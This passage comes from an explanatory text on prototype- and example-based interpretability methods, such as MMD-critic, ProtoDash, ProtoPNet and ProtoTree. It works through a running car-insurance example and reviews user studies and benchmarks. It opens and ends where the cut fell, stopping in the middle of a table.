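Suppose that two other drivers, with 4 and 5 night trips, had accidents, and that the radius is 1.5. A ball around the driver with 1 trip covers three safe drivers and nobody who had an accident, for a gain of almost 3. A ball around the nurse would cover only the nurse and the driver with 5 trips, who had an accident, for a gain slightly below zero. The safe class therefore gets only one prototype, the driver with 1 trip, and the nurse remains uncovered. The accident class gets the driver with 4 trips as its prototype. Bien and Tibshirani turn their method into a classifier by giving each case the class of its nearest prototype. If the insurer did this,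 it would expect the nurse to have an accident. With a radius of 0.5, all six drivers would become prototypes.

Bien and Tibshirani tried the method on 7,291 handwritten digits from American postcodes. The data had about as many 0s as 1s, but the first 88 prototypes included many more 0s because people write 0 in more ways. The method chose 7s with and without a serif but left out those that looked too much like a 1. These prototypes show clearly what a 7 looks like, but they do not show that some 7s are easy to mistake for something else.

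### Matching the whole class

MMD-critic, the method of Kim and colleagues, chooses prototypes whose distribution is as close as possible to that of the data, then looks for records that the prototypes represent badly. It measures the similarity of two records with a function called a kernel, which returns a number. For the drivers, a simple kernel is 2 to the power of minus the distance, which gives identical records a similarity of 1 and halves it for each night trip by which two records differ.

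The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two sets of records are. In principle, it takes every function in a large family that the kernel defines, compares the function's average over one set with its average over the other, and reports the biggest difference. Nobody has to search through the functions, because the square of the discrepancy depends only on similarities:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ Σₛ k(xᵢ, s) + (1/m²) Σₛₜ k(s, t)

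Here i and j run over all n records, and s and t over the m prototypes. The first term is the average similarity within the data, which is 0.420 for the four safe drivers whichever prototypes are chosen. The second term rewards prototypes that resemble many records, and the third penalises prototypes that resemble one another.

| Night trips | Average similarity to all four drivers | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness value when 1 is the prototype |
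|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.441 | 0.537 | −0.059 |
| 1 | 0.508 | 0.404 | −0.492 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.514 | −0.047 |
| 6 | 0.277 | 0.865 | 0.246 |

The driver with 1 trip has the lowest discrepancy and becomes the first prototype. The greedy search then keeps that driver and tries adding each of the others. Adding the driver with 0 trips gives a squared discrepancy of 0.221, adding the driver with 2 gives 0.209, and adding the nurse, who has 6, gives 0.150, so the nurse becomes the second prototype. The nurse is less typical than the others, but a second ordinary driver would mostly repeat the first.

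### Why a greedy search can be good enough

The search tries to raise a score equal to the average similarity within the data minus the squared discrepancy. Greedy search comes with a guarantee if this score is monotone and submodular. Monotone means that adding a prototype never lowers the score. Submodular means that adding a prototype to a set raises the score by no more than adding it to a smaller set contained in that set.

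Suppose the best possible set of m prototypes scores higher than the current set by some gap. Adding all m of them would close the gap, so, with diminishing returns, at least one of them alone must close at least 1/m of it. The greedy search picks the best single addition, so each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. The greedy set therefore gets at least 63% of the best possible score.

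Real kernels rarely meet the conditions for this guarantee, which Jitkrittum (2017) lists in a journal-club talk. One is that the similarity between any two different records is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of a record's similarity to itself. For the four drivers that limit is 1/85, but even the least similar pair, 0 and 6, has a similarity of 1/64. For 1,000 drivers the limit is about one in a billion. A steep enough kernel can satisfy it, but only by giving every pair of people a similarity near zero. All sets of the same size then get nearly the same score, so the guarantee means very little. Kim and colleagues hoped to find weaker conditions.

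The greedy search often finds a good set even without a guarantee. In the driver example, it first picks 1 and 6, and no other pair scores higher. For three prototypes, it adds 0 and scores 0.363, while the best set (0, 2 and 6) scores 0.375. The search can't find that set because it never drops its first choice, 1.

### Finding what the prototypes miss

MMD-critic finds criticisms with the witness function, which is the function that produces the biggest difference in averages. Its value at a record x is the record's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes:

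f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σₛ k(x, s)

A positive value means records like x are more common in the data than among the prototypes, and a negative value means they are less common. MMD-critic ignores the sign and picks the non-prototype records with the largest values. With 1 as the only prototype, the nurse has a value of 0.246, about four times as large as any other candidate's, and so becomes the criticism.

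If the insurer allows two prototypes, the nurse is one of them and can't be a criticism. The new criticism is the driver who never goes out at night, with a value of 0.184, though few people would call that driver unusual. The value is high because the nurse now makes up half of the prototypes but only a quarter of the class, so the ordinary drivers are underrepresented. The outcome also depends on how the search breaks ties, because the pair 0 and 2 has exactly the same discrepancy as 1 and 6, and choosing it would keep the nurse as the criticism. An insurer that calls someone an exception to the typical safe driver should therefore say how many prototypes it allowed.

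A class may also contain many similar exceptions. If 50 nurses had the same record, they would all have the same witness value and could fill the whole list of criticisms. To prevent this, MMD-critic scores a set of criticisms by their total witness value plus the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. For two criticisms with a similarity of k, the determinant is 1 − k². Two identical nurses give a determinant of 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the method never picks both. For two drivers who differ by one night trip, the logarithm is −0.29, which is enough to cancel the nurse's witness value.

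*MARGIN* (2017), a method for finding prototypes and criticisms together, starts from the same discrepancy but looks for regions where the scores of neighbouring records vary sharply. The paper reports that a model trained only on MARGIN's criticisms made more errors than one trained on MMD-critic's. It treats this as a good sign, since criticisms should be poor examples to generalise from. But training on mislabelled or damaged records would also cause more errors, and those records wouldn't help anyone understand the class.

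### Giving prototypes different weights

MMD-critic counts every prototype equally, so choosing the nurse distorted the summary of the drivers. *ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) gives each prototype a weight of zero or more. It repeatedly adds the record that would improve the match fastest, recalculating all the weights each time. For the four drivers, it also picks 1 and then 6, but with weights of about 0.50 and 0.26, so the ordinary driver counts almost twice as much as the nurse.

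In ProtoDash, criticisms are the prototypes with the lowest weights. The nurse is therefore both a prototype and a criticism, which is perhaps a fair description. But the criticism label is no more stable than it is in MMD-critic. If the insurer allows a third prototype, ProtoDash adds the driver with no night trips at a weight of 0.25, just below the nurse's 0.26, and that driver becomes the criticism instead. The abstract of a later version, *Efficient Data Representation by Selecting Prototypes with Importance Weights*, equates criticisms with outliers. A low weight seems a weak reason to call someone an outlier, because it may only mean that another prototype already represents most of the people like them.

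The weights also change the guarantee, because the score is now only weakly submodular. A ratio γ measures how close the score comes to having diminishing returns. A slower greedy version gets at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best possible score, which is 63% if γ is 1 and 39% if it is 0.5. ProtoDash guarantees a smaller fraction, but it ran more than three times as fast in the experiments and gave almost the same results. Although weaker, these guarantees cover any symmetric positive definite kernel, which includes most kernels in common use.

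ProtoDash can also choose records from one group to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used it on data from a large retailer with about 80 million customers, picking the roughly 1.5 million regular customers who best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. A model trained on both groups predicted spending better than one trained on all the customers. This is a useful way to select training data, but it is little evidence of how well prototypes work as explanations, because nobody can read 1.5 million of them.

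If the second group contains only one person, the method becomes a search for similar cases. A lender could use ProtoDash to find past applicants who represent a new one. It would pick the most similar applicant first, then add others who account for what the first leaves out. IBM's AI Explainability 360 toolkit includes such an example with loan data.

Gurumoorthy and colleagues also used ProtoDash to find which of 40 American health questionnaires best represented which others. The questionnaires on early childhood and occupation best matched the one on income, and the researchers concluded that these factors primarily affect a person's income. The method doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares the distributions of two sets of records, which can match closely without either affecting the other.

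### Summarising the data or summarising the model

The insurer can run all of these methods without a model. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) calls MMD-critic a "before the model" method because it analyses only the dataset. The word "criticism" can wrongly suggest that a model is needed. It comes from Bayesian statistics, where researchers criticise a statistical model by looking for data that it fits badly. In MMD-critic, the prototypes take the place of that model. Even one of the reviewers of the MMD-critic paper at NIPS, the conference that published it in 2016, summarised it as a method for finding examples where a model performs badly.

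Suppose the insurer's model predicts an accident for anyone who makes more than three night trips a week. If the insurer groups drivers by what happened to them, the nurse belongs with the safe drivers and is their criticism. If it groups them by what the model predicts, the nurse joins the drivers with 4 and 5 trips, and the prototype of that group is the driver with 5. The first summary shows that some people often drive at night without having accidents. Sarah would learn about the insurer's model only from the second summary, which shows that the model predicts accidents for all such people.

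Only the labels changed between these two summaries. One version of Kim and colleagues' kernel sets the similarity of two records to zero if their labels differ, and the labels can be recorded outcomes or predictions. Predicted labels show which people the model groups together, but they can't show which features it used, because the kernel still measures similarity on features that the insurer chose.

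Using latent features changes which examples count as similar. To summarise photographs of dog breeds, Kim and colleagues described each photograph by 2,048 numbers from a neural network built by other researchers. The criticisms included a black-and-white picture, dogs in motion and dogs in costumes. These pictures were unusual in that network's representation, and another network might have led to different criticisms. The aim was to summarise the photographs, but the same calculation could have been used to try to explain the network. Jitkrittum asked, among other questions about the paper, how much the choice of network affected the results.

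Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, argue that MMD-critic with latent features accounts only indirectly for how a classifier tells classes apart. They instead select examples by how hard it is to change the classifier's answer. Their method alters an image in tiny steps, each designed to push the classifier towards a mistake. Images still classified correctly after ten steps are prototypes, and those misclassified after one step are criticisms. Because the selection depends on where the classifier's boundaries lie, it summarises the model as well as the images.

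Stock and Cisse used prototypes and criticisms to examine what an image classifier had learned about the class "basketball". About 55% of the training photographs for that class showed at least one white person, and 53% showed at least one Black person. Among the prototypes they inspected, 44% showed a white person and 78% a Black person, compared with 90% and about 20% of the criticisms. A summary of the training data should have been roughly balanced, so the imbalance suggested something about the classifier. Stock and Cisse then tested it on pairs of similar photographs from the internet in which the main visible difference was skin colour. The classifier labelled all the pictures of Black people as basketball and gave the others different labels. They inspected only a small selection of images and did not establish why the classifier had learned this association, but the test with new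 photographs makes a chance result less likely.

### Do criticisms help people understand a class?

Kim and colleagues ran a pilot study in which people assigned each photograph of an animal to one of six groups, such as red fox or kit fox. The paper reports four participants, all men, but a slide in Jitkrittum's talk gives the number as three. Each participant answered three practice questions and then 18 test questions. The study presented the groups in four ways, three of which used the same number of images.

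| What people saw for each group | Correct answers | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|
| Prototypes and criticisms | 87.5% | 1.37 |
| Prototypes only | 75% | 1.04 |
| Random images | 55% | 1.31 |
| All the images | 56% | 1.86 |

Prototypes seem to have helped, and one participant said that the criticisms made it easier to see which features of the prototypes defined the group. But if the questions were evenly divided, each percentage is based on about 18 answers, and the advantage of adding criticisms is only about two answers. People also took about a third longer with criticisms than with prototypes alone. Kim and colleagues called the study preliminary and planned a larger one.

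Stock and Cisse ran a similar test with many more people, recruited online. Each question showed six classes with six images each, either six prototypes or three prototypes and three criticisms. They compared their own method with MMD-critic and with a simpler method, which used images the classifier was very confident about as prototypes and images it was unsure about as criticisms. They kept 1,600 answers after discarding those that took less than 20 seconds or more than three minutes.

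| How the images were chosen | Prototypes only | Prototypes and criticisms | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to altered images | 55.02% | 57.06% | +2.04 |
| MMD-critic | 53.18% | 50.64% | −2.54 |
| Classifier's confidence | 52.44% | 49.36% | −3.08 |
| At random | 49.80% | – | – |

In Stock and Cisse's results, scores were higher with criticisms only for the method they had designed, and lower for the other two methods, including MMD-critic. This contradicts their statement that adding criticisms "always helps".

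None of these differences is large enough to rely on. The paper gives a "std" of about 3.2 points for each score. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong answers would be close to 50 points, so these must be standard errors, which describe the uncertainty of each average. The standard error of a difference between two such scores is about 4.6 points, more than any of the three effects of adding criticisms. Even the largest gap between any two conditions, 7.7 points, is less than twice that. The results don't show that criticisms help, or even that carefully chosen prototypes beat random images. Since the number of images stayed at six, each criticism took the place of a prototype, so the study didn't test whether people would benefit from seeing criticisms in addition to a full set of prototypes.

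Both studies tested whether people could recognise members of a class. Someone could do this perfectly without being able to predict a classifier's mistakes.

In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022), people explained a classifier's mistakes on digits and simple drawings by editing the images. Many algorithms make the smallest edit that changes the predicted class. People made larger edits, which brought the images closer to prototypes that MMD-critic had chosen for the other class. This suggests that the prototypes resemble what people have in mind when they picture a class, at least for simple drawings.

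### Scoring prototypes automatically

User studies are expensive, so researchers also evaluate prototypes computationally. Bien and Tibshirani tested how accurately a classifier labelled new digits by giving each one the label of its nearest prototype, and so did Kim and colleagues. On the postcode digits, MMD-critic's prototypes did about as well as, or better than, those from set cover and k-medoids, and their advantage was clearest when there were only a few prototypes. A good result shows that the prototypes preserve the differences between classes, which is again a fact about the data.

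*From Confusion to Clarity* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader benchmark, ProtoScore, mainly for neural networks that learn prototypes during training. It gives nine scores between 0 and 1 and averages them with equal weight. Correctness, for example, is the share of records that the model gives the same prediction as their prototype. To measure input completeness, ProtoScore clusters the data in latent space and calculates the share of clusters that have a prototype near the centre. Compactness depends only on the number of prototypes. One prototype scores 1, four score 0.79, and ten score about 0.5.

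Monke and colleagues tried two methods on recordings of normal and abnormal heartbeats. One version of the second method scored 1.00 for correctness and 0.00 for input completeness. Its prototypes always received the same prediction as the records they stood for, but none was close enough to the centre of a cluster to count as representative. Its total was 0.59, not far below the first method's 0.65 to 0.68. A user who saw only the totals would not know that these prototypes matched the model's predictions but summarised the data poorly. Monke and colleagues advise looking at the individual scores too.

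Three of the scores, including the one for confidence, also depend on the scale of the latent space, because each is the exponential of minus an average distance. As the formulas stand, halving every latent distance would raise all three without changing which prototype is nearest to any record. ProtoScore requires a latent space, so it can't assess prototypes that MMD-critic picks from a plain table of drivers, and it has no score for criticisms. It also doesn't measure whether the prototypes suit their users and agree with what those users already know, which Monke and colleagues say only user studies can establish.

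## How does a neural network classify by comparison with prototypes?

MMD-critic picks prototypes that summarise a set of records. Some neural networks instead learn prototypes during training and classify each new input by its distance from them. The earliest work compared whole records or pictures, while later networks compare parts.

### From whole cases to parts

In *The Bayesian Case Model*, Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015) described a model that sorts unlabelled records into clusters. It represents each cluster by one real record, called its prototype, and a list of the features that matter for that cluster. They illustrated it with 240 computer-generated smiley faces. One cluster had a square green face as its prototype and only colour and shape on its list, so its other members could have any eyes and mouth.

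In the model, each cluster produces records by partly copying its prototype. For a feature on the list, the prototype's value has a weight of λ(1 + c), and every other value has a weight of λ. The smiley-face example used λ = 1 and c = 50, so if faces came in three colours, about 51 in every 53 faces in that cluster would be green. Features off the list can take any value with roughly equal probability. The program searches for the prototypes, lists and clusters that together best fit the actual records.

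An explanation from this model would avoid Goodman's objection, because it lists the respects in which a record resembles its prototype. But the model does not predict labels by itself, so the researchers passed each record's mix of clusters to a separate classifier.

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) builds the comparison into the classifier. Its network for handwritten digits has an encoder, which compresses the 784 pixels of an image into 40 numbers, and a decoder, which turns 40 numbers back into an image. The network learns 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, it measures the squared distance from the encoded image to each prototype and computes a weighted sum of those distances for each class. Two extra terms in the training loss keep every prototype close to some encoded training image and every encoded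 training image close to some prototype. The network classified 99.22% of new digits correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar complexity.

People can look at these prototypes because the decoder draws them. This worked for digits, but Chen and colleagues report that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when trained on natural photographs. Each prototype also stood for a whole image, so it could not match a bird's head separately from its wing. Chen and colleagues solved both problems with the bird classifier, ProtoPNet, by using patches of real photographs as prototypes.

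### How ProtoPNet scores a photograph

ProtoPNet begins with the layers of an ordinary image-recognition network. They turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a feature map, a grid of 7 by 7 cells with a few hundred numbers in each. Each of the 49 cells is a latent patch and corresponds roughly to one region of the photograph. A prototype is a list of numbers of the same length, so the network can measure the squared distance, d², between any prototype and any patch. It converts each distance into a similarity:

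similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The small constant ε prevents division by zero when a patch and a prototype are identical. The similarity is highest in that case and falls towards zero as the distance between them grows.

For each prototype, ProtoPNet keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities. A head prototype can therefore match a head anywhere in the photograph, but a second matching patch doesn't raise the similarity. For each class, the network then multiplies each prototype's similarity by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Softmax then converts the class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

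Suppose a small ProtoPNet classifies birds as either clay-coloured sparrows or Brewer's sparrows, with two prototypes for each species and ε = 0.0001. For now, each prototype counts only towards its own species, with a weight of 1.

| Prototype | Squared distance to nearest patch | Similarity | Points for clay-coloured | Points for Brewer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clay-coloured head | 0.02 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 0 |
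| Clay-coloured wing | 0.20 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Brewer's head | 0.30 | 1.47 | 0 | 1.47 |
| Brewer's wing | 0.03 | 3.53 | 0 | 3.53 |
| Total | | | 5.72 | 5.00 |

The network chooses the clay-coloured sparrow with a probability of 67%. A birdwatcher could see from the table that the head favours one species and the wing the other, and could check in the photograph whether the network has matched the wing sensibly.

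### How the prototypes come to be real patches

Training has three stages. In the first, the network adjusts the prototypes and the layers that produce the patches, while the final weights stay fixed. It tries to minimise

cross-entropy + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost

Cross-entropy penalises wrong classifications. The cluster cost is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over the training photographs. Reducing it ensures that most photographs of a clay-coloured sparrow contain a patch close to one of that species' prototypes. The separation cost is minus the same average calculated with prototypes of the wrong species, so reducing it pushes patches away from those prototypes.

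After this stage, a prototype is a point in latent space that may not exactly match any real patch. In the second stage, projection, ProtoPNet replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training photographs of its own species, so later comparisons use values computed from a real photograph. To display the prototype, a program maps its similarities back onto that photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of values.

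Projection moves the prototypes, which could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues proved that a correct prediction stays correct after projection if the prototypes move only a little and the leading class is far enough ahead. With the ten prototypes per class that they used, their formula requires a lead of more than 20 log 2 over the second class, or odds of over a million to one. The proof also assumes that each prototype affects only its own class's score. The network may still classify closer cases correctly after projection, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

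In the third stage, training adjusts only the final weights to improve accuracy. It can then repeat all three stages.

### Can a prototype count against a class?

The original ProtoPNet paper allows the final weights to be negative, though later descriptions disagree about this. In the first stage, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The third stage penalises the size of the weights for other classes, which pushes them towards zero but lets them stay negative. Chen and colleagues wanted the network to rely less on arguments of the form "this is a Brewer's sparrow because it isn't a clay-coloured one". In *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on part-prototype models, Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) write that ProtoPNet constrains the final weights to be positive.

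A single leftover negative weight can change the prediction. If the Brewer's wing prototype keeps its weight of −0.5 for the clay-coloured sparrow, the clay-coloured total falls by half of 3.53, from 5.72 to 3.95, and Brewer's sparrow wins with a probability of 74%. An explanation that listed only each species' own prototypes would still show 5.72 points for the losing species and 5.00 for the winner.

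Researchers also disagree about whether negative evidence is a fault. In *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) list it as a shortcoming of earlier models and allow only positive evidence in their own. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) explains that another successor, NP-ProtoPNet, fixes the final layer and deliberately uses negative evidence to improve accuracy. People identify birds partly by what is missing, so negative evidence seems acceptable as long as the explanation includes it.

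### Too many prototypes

With ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, ProtoPNet makes 2,000 comparisons for every photograph, and a user would have to look at all of them to follow the whole calculation. Elhadri and colleagues attribute much of the redundancy among the prototypes to the fixed number per class, because species often share a feature that separates them from other groups, such as a white chest, and the network has to learn it again for each species.

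Nauta, van Bree and Seifert (2020), in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*, arranged the prototypes in a decision tree called ProtoTree. At each branching point, the network finds the patch of the photograph closest to one prototype and computes a similarity of e^(−d), where d is the distance between them. It uses this similarity as the probability that the part shown in the prototype is present, and so as the probability of sending the photograph right instead of left. Suppose the similarities are 0.9 for a red chest, 0.8 for a black wing and 0.1 for a black stripe near the eye. The path for a scarlet tanager requires the first two parts but not the third, so its probability is 0.9 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.1), or about 65%. During training, every leaf contributes to the prediction in proportion to the probability of its path.

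A tree with nine levels starts with 511 prototypes. Nauta and colleagues then removed the branches whose leaves barely distinguished between species, which left about 202 prototypes without noticeably reducing accuracy. Following only the most probable path gave the same answer as the full calculation for 99.9% of test photographs, and that path contained about eight comparisons on average. However, prototypes near the top of the tree have to divide all the species into two groups, and Nauta and colleagues found that the meaning of these prototypes was sometimes unclear.

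ProtoPool, the model of Rymarczyk and colleagues, scores classes much as ProtoPNet does, but it lets classes share prototypes from a common pool and learns during training which class should use which. It also changes the similarity score to discourage prototypes of the background. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains that the score increases with the gap between a prototype's highest similarity in the photograph and its average similarity. The gap is large for a prototype of a head that matches only one cell, and zero for a prototype of plain sky that matches all 49 cells equally well.

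According to Elhadri and colleagues, a small set of prototypes is easier to read, but a larger set lets the network learn more meaningful prototypes, and nobody knows how to find the best number for a given task.

### Prototypes that mix several things

PIP-Net, another successor, aims for prototypes that correspond to parts people would recognise. It has no separate layer of prototypes, as *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024) describes. Instead, each number in a cell of the feature map is the score for one prototype. A softmax makes the scores in each cell add up to 1, so a higher score for one prototype leaves less for the others. The configuration that *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) used for chest X-rays had 768 prototypes. PIP-Net keeps each prototype's highest score anywhere in the image, then combines these scores using weights that cannot be negative and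 are mostly zero. It can also abstain when it finds no confident match.

PIP-Net lacks the direct link that projection created. Each of its prototypes is a channel of the network, illustrated by the ten training patches that activate the channel most. These patches can show different things. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) give the example of a prototype that responds both to throats and to heads of a different colour. Researchers measure how consistent a prototype is by its purity, the fraction of its patches that overlap with the same part of the object. Michalski and colleagues cite a purity of 0.92 for one underlying network but only 0.63 for another, so purity depends heavily on the network that produces the feature map.

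Michalski and colleagues' system, YoursProtoP, lets users split a prototype that mixes two concepts. A program first looks for prototypes whose patches form separate groups in latent space. If the user agrees that one of these mixes two concepts, they sort some of its patches into two sets. The system copies the prototype, freezes the rest of the network, and trains each copy to respond to a different set and not to other patches. It then briefly retrains the final weights for the two copies. Users decide which concepts to separate, so two people could end up with different prototypes for the same task. Each would get an explanation that suits them better, but the two explanations would describe slightly different models.

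### Removing a prototype without retraining

Some prototypes are clear but unwanted. In one ProtoTree, a prototype showing a green leaf helped distinguish the grey catbird from the black tern, because photographs of terns usually show sky or water. A user can spot this easily, but fixing it by retraining the network with new constraints can take days.

*Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by preparing many good models in advance. A Rashomon set contains all the models of a given type whose loss is below a chosen limit. Finding every such network would be impossible in practice, so the paper's method, Proto-RSet, keeps the feature map and the prototypes fixed and varies only the final weights. It also lets each prototype count only towards its own class, which makes the main matrix in the calculation 40,000 times smaller for 200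 species.

Near the best weights, w*, the loss rises roughly like the sides of a bowl:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

Here H is the Hessian, the measure of curvature used in influence functions. All the weights with a loss below the limit therefore lie inside an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere in many dimensions. Removing a prototype means setting its weight to zero, which restricts the weights to a flat surface. Any point on this surface that lies inside the ellipsoid is an acceptable model without that prototype. If the surface misses the ellipsoid, the program can report that the model needs the prototype to perform well.

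Donnelly and colleagues tested this on three photo datasets, with six underlying networks for each. Preparing the set always took less than 20 minutes, and accuracy on new photos stayed about as high when they removed up to 100 random prototypes. Only setting the removed prototypes' weights to zero reduced accuracy, because the remaining weights also have to change. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. A user who removes the green leaf should therefore check the new scoring sheet, since the feature map is unchanged and another prototype could respond to the same background.

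### Accuracy beside ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues trained six standard networks to identify birds in cropped photographs, both with and without the prototype layer.

| Underlying network | With prototypes | Without prototypes | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
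| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Prototypes improved the two weakest networks and made the other four less accurate. Chen and colleagues reached 84.8% accuracy by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets, and they describe this result as on par with some of the best models of the time. But a combination of three networks has an advantage over a single one, and the user has three times as many prototypes to read. On uncropped photographs, their combination scored 80.8%, while the best ordinary model in their comparison scored 86.5%.

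ProtoTree was 82.2% accurate and ProtoPNet 79.2%, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Nauta and colleagues used a larger underlying network for ProtoTree and first trained it on photographs of plants and animals, whereas ProtoPNet started from a network trained on general images. Three competing models without prototypes scored between 85.8% and 87.5%. Five ProtoTrees together reached 87.2%, but a reader would have to follow up to 45 comparisons for each photograph.

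Both comparisons are several years old, and newer underlying networks would raise the scores with or without prototypes. Elhadri and colleagues still consider part-prototype models uncompetitive with the best ordinary networks, and list better accuracy as the first of their five research directions. They also found that the number of new papers had fallen in 2024 and 2025 after years of growth, possibly because the remaining problems are hard. Meanwhile, models such as ProtoViT have added prototypes to transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of an image.

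### What does a match mean?

Even a single, well-chosen prototype leaves the user with the problem Goodman described. A similarity of 3.93 shows that two patches are close in latent space, but not whether the network compared their colour, shape or texture. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) proposed testing this by changing one property of an image, such as its colour, and measuring whether the prototype still matches. The later model LucidPPN separates colour from the other features during training, but leaves shape and texture mixed together.

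Rectangles can also contain too much. Elhadri and colleagues show prototypes from a ProtoPNet that predicts house prices from pictures of neighbourhoods. Each rectangle covers several elements of a scene, so a viewer can easily pick the one that fits their own idea of an expensive street. Showing several patches for each prototype helps, but users still have to work out what the patches have in common. In medical images, some prototypes fall outside the region that matters for the diagnosis. A separate question, about faithfulness, is whether the highlighted patch produced the score.

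### Why tables are harder

Lenders and insurers mostly work with tables, where part-prototypes are almost never used. Of the 53 papers that Elhadri and colleagues surveyed, 42 concern images. The others cover text, sequences, graphs, sound, video and combinations of data types, and the survey has no category for tables. One model outside that count classifies Alzheimer's disease from brain scans and patient data, but age is the only patient data it uses.

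Karolczak and Stefanowski explain why designers cannot simply attach ProtoPNet's prototype layer to a network for tables. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, so a small square is a reasonable candidate for a part. The columns of a table have no natural order, and Sarah's mileage may be next to her age or at the other end of her record. A network would have to learn which columns belong together. ProtoPNet compares each prototype with only 49 patches, but a table with 500 columns contains more than 20 million possible groups of three.

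Searching for the best match is also unnecessary with tabular data. A bird's head can appear anywhere in a photograph, so it makes sense to compare a head prototype with every patch. In an insurer's table, night driving always appears in the same column, so there is no reason to compare a prototype of night driving with someone's age.

Mixed data types and irrelevant columns also make distances between records unreliable. Karolczak and Stefanowski think a network could avoid some of these problems by measuring distance in a smaller latent space. It would then have to translate each prototype back into readable conditions, such as more than 20% of driving at night and over 700 miles a month. For images, projecting the prototype onto a real patch solves this problem because people can look at the patch. A real driver's values would give only a single point, so Sarah would still not know how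 far her share of night driving could be from 20% and still match the prototype.

Karolczak and Stefanowski describe a few partial attempts. One method requires users to define each concept by collecting examples that do and do not show it, so it cannot find a pattern that nobody suspected. TabCBM selects groups of columns but not particular values, so it could show that income and debt matter together, but not whether the concept is low income with high debt or the reverse. A third method relies on the normal ranges for laboratory tests, which have no equivalent in most lending data. Researchers also lack tables in which the correct concepts are known, so they can't easily check whether a network has found a real pattern. Even a successful design would have to compete with boosted decision trees, which often outperform neural networks on tables.

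The Bayesian Case Model came close to what Karolczak and Stefanowski want. It describes each cluster by a real record and a list of the features that matter, which is in effect a part-prototype for a table. With drivers instead of smiley faces, one cluster might have Claire as its prototype and only mileage and night driving on its list. But the model clusters drivers without regard to who had an accident. The insurer would first have to divide numbers such as mileage into bands, and would still need a separate classifier to set Sarah's premium.

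## Do the examples shown reflect how the model decided?

A similar case found after the model has made its prediction may have played no part in the calculation, whereas ProtoPNet makes its prediction by adding up the similarities it displays. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation and found that both can mislead people about the reasons for a prediction.

### When the neighbours contradict the decision

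Dodge objects that an explanation by similar cases makes almost no use of the decision boundary, even though the boundary determined the outcome, so the evidence can contradict the decision. Suppose the insurer's model predicts that Sarah will have an accident, but the explanation shows that only one of the ten drivers most similar to her had one. Dodge calls this a self-refuting explanation. If five of the ten had accidents, the evidence would merely be weak. In an earlier study of a real model, Dodge and colleagues found contradictions in 16% of the test cases.

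Contradictions arise because a count of neighbours is a kind of prediction. The insurer is in effect running a nearest-neighbour classifier alongside its model and giving the classifier's result as the reason for the model's. Sarah will notice if the two results disagree and will find the explanation more convincing if they agree, but even then she won't learn from it how the model reached its answer.

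The insurer could avoid contradictions by searching only among drivers who had accidents, but this would hide a useful warning without making the explanation more faithful. A contradiction doesn't prove the model wrong, since, as Dodge points out, even a classifier that is right 99.9% of the time will mishandle some cases.

Comparing cases by their values in a neural network's last hidden layer partly answers this objection, even though neural networks don't predict from weighted cases as random forests do. Two cases with identical values in that layer must get the same prediction, because the output depends only on those values, and two with similar values will usually get similar predictions. The distance between cases still doesn't show where the decision boundary is, but the examples should contradict the prediction less often.

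### Minimum requirements for a measure of similarity

Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They compared 14 measures on six datasets of images, text and tables, using logistic regression and neural network models. They set three tests that they describe as minimal requirements.

In the model randomisation test, a similarity measure ranks all the training records by their similarity to a new case, once using the trained model and once using an untrained one with random parameters. If the two rankings are much the same, the measure does not reflect what the model learned. In the identical class test, the most similar record must belong to the class that the model predicted for the new case.

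For the identical subclass test, Hanawa and colleagues randomly divided the original classes into two groups and trained a model to tell the groups apart. One group might contain cats and lorries, and the other frogs and aeroplanes. The record most similar to a cat should still be a cat. The table gives average pass rates for some of the measures.

| Measure | Depends on the model | Identical class | Identical subclass |
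|---|---|---|---|
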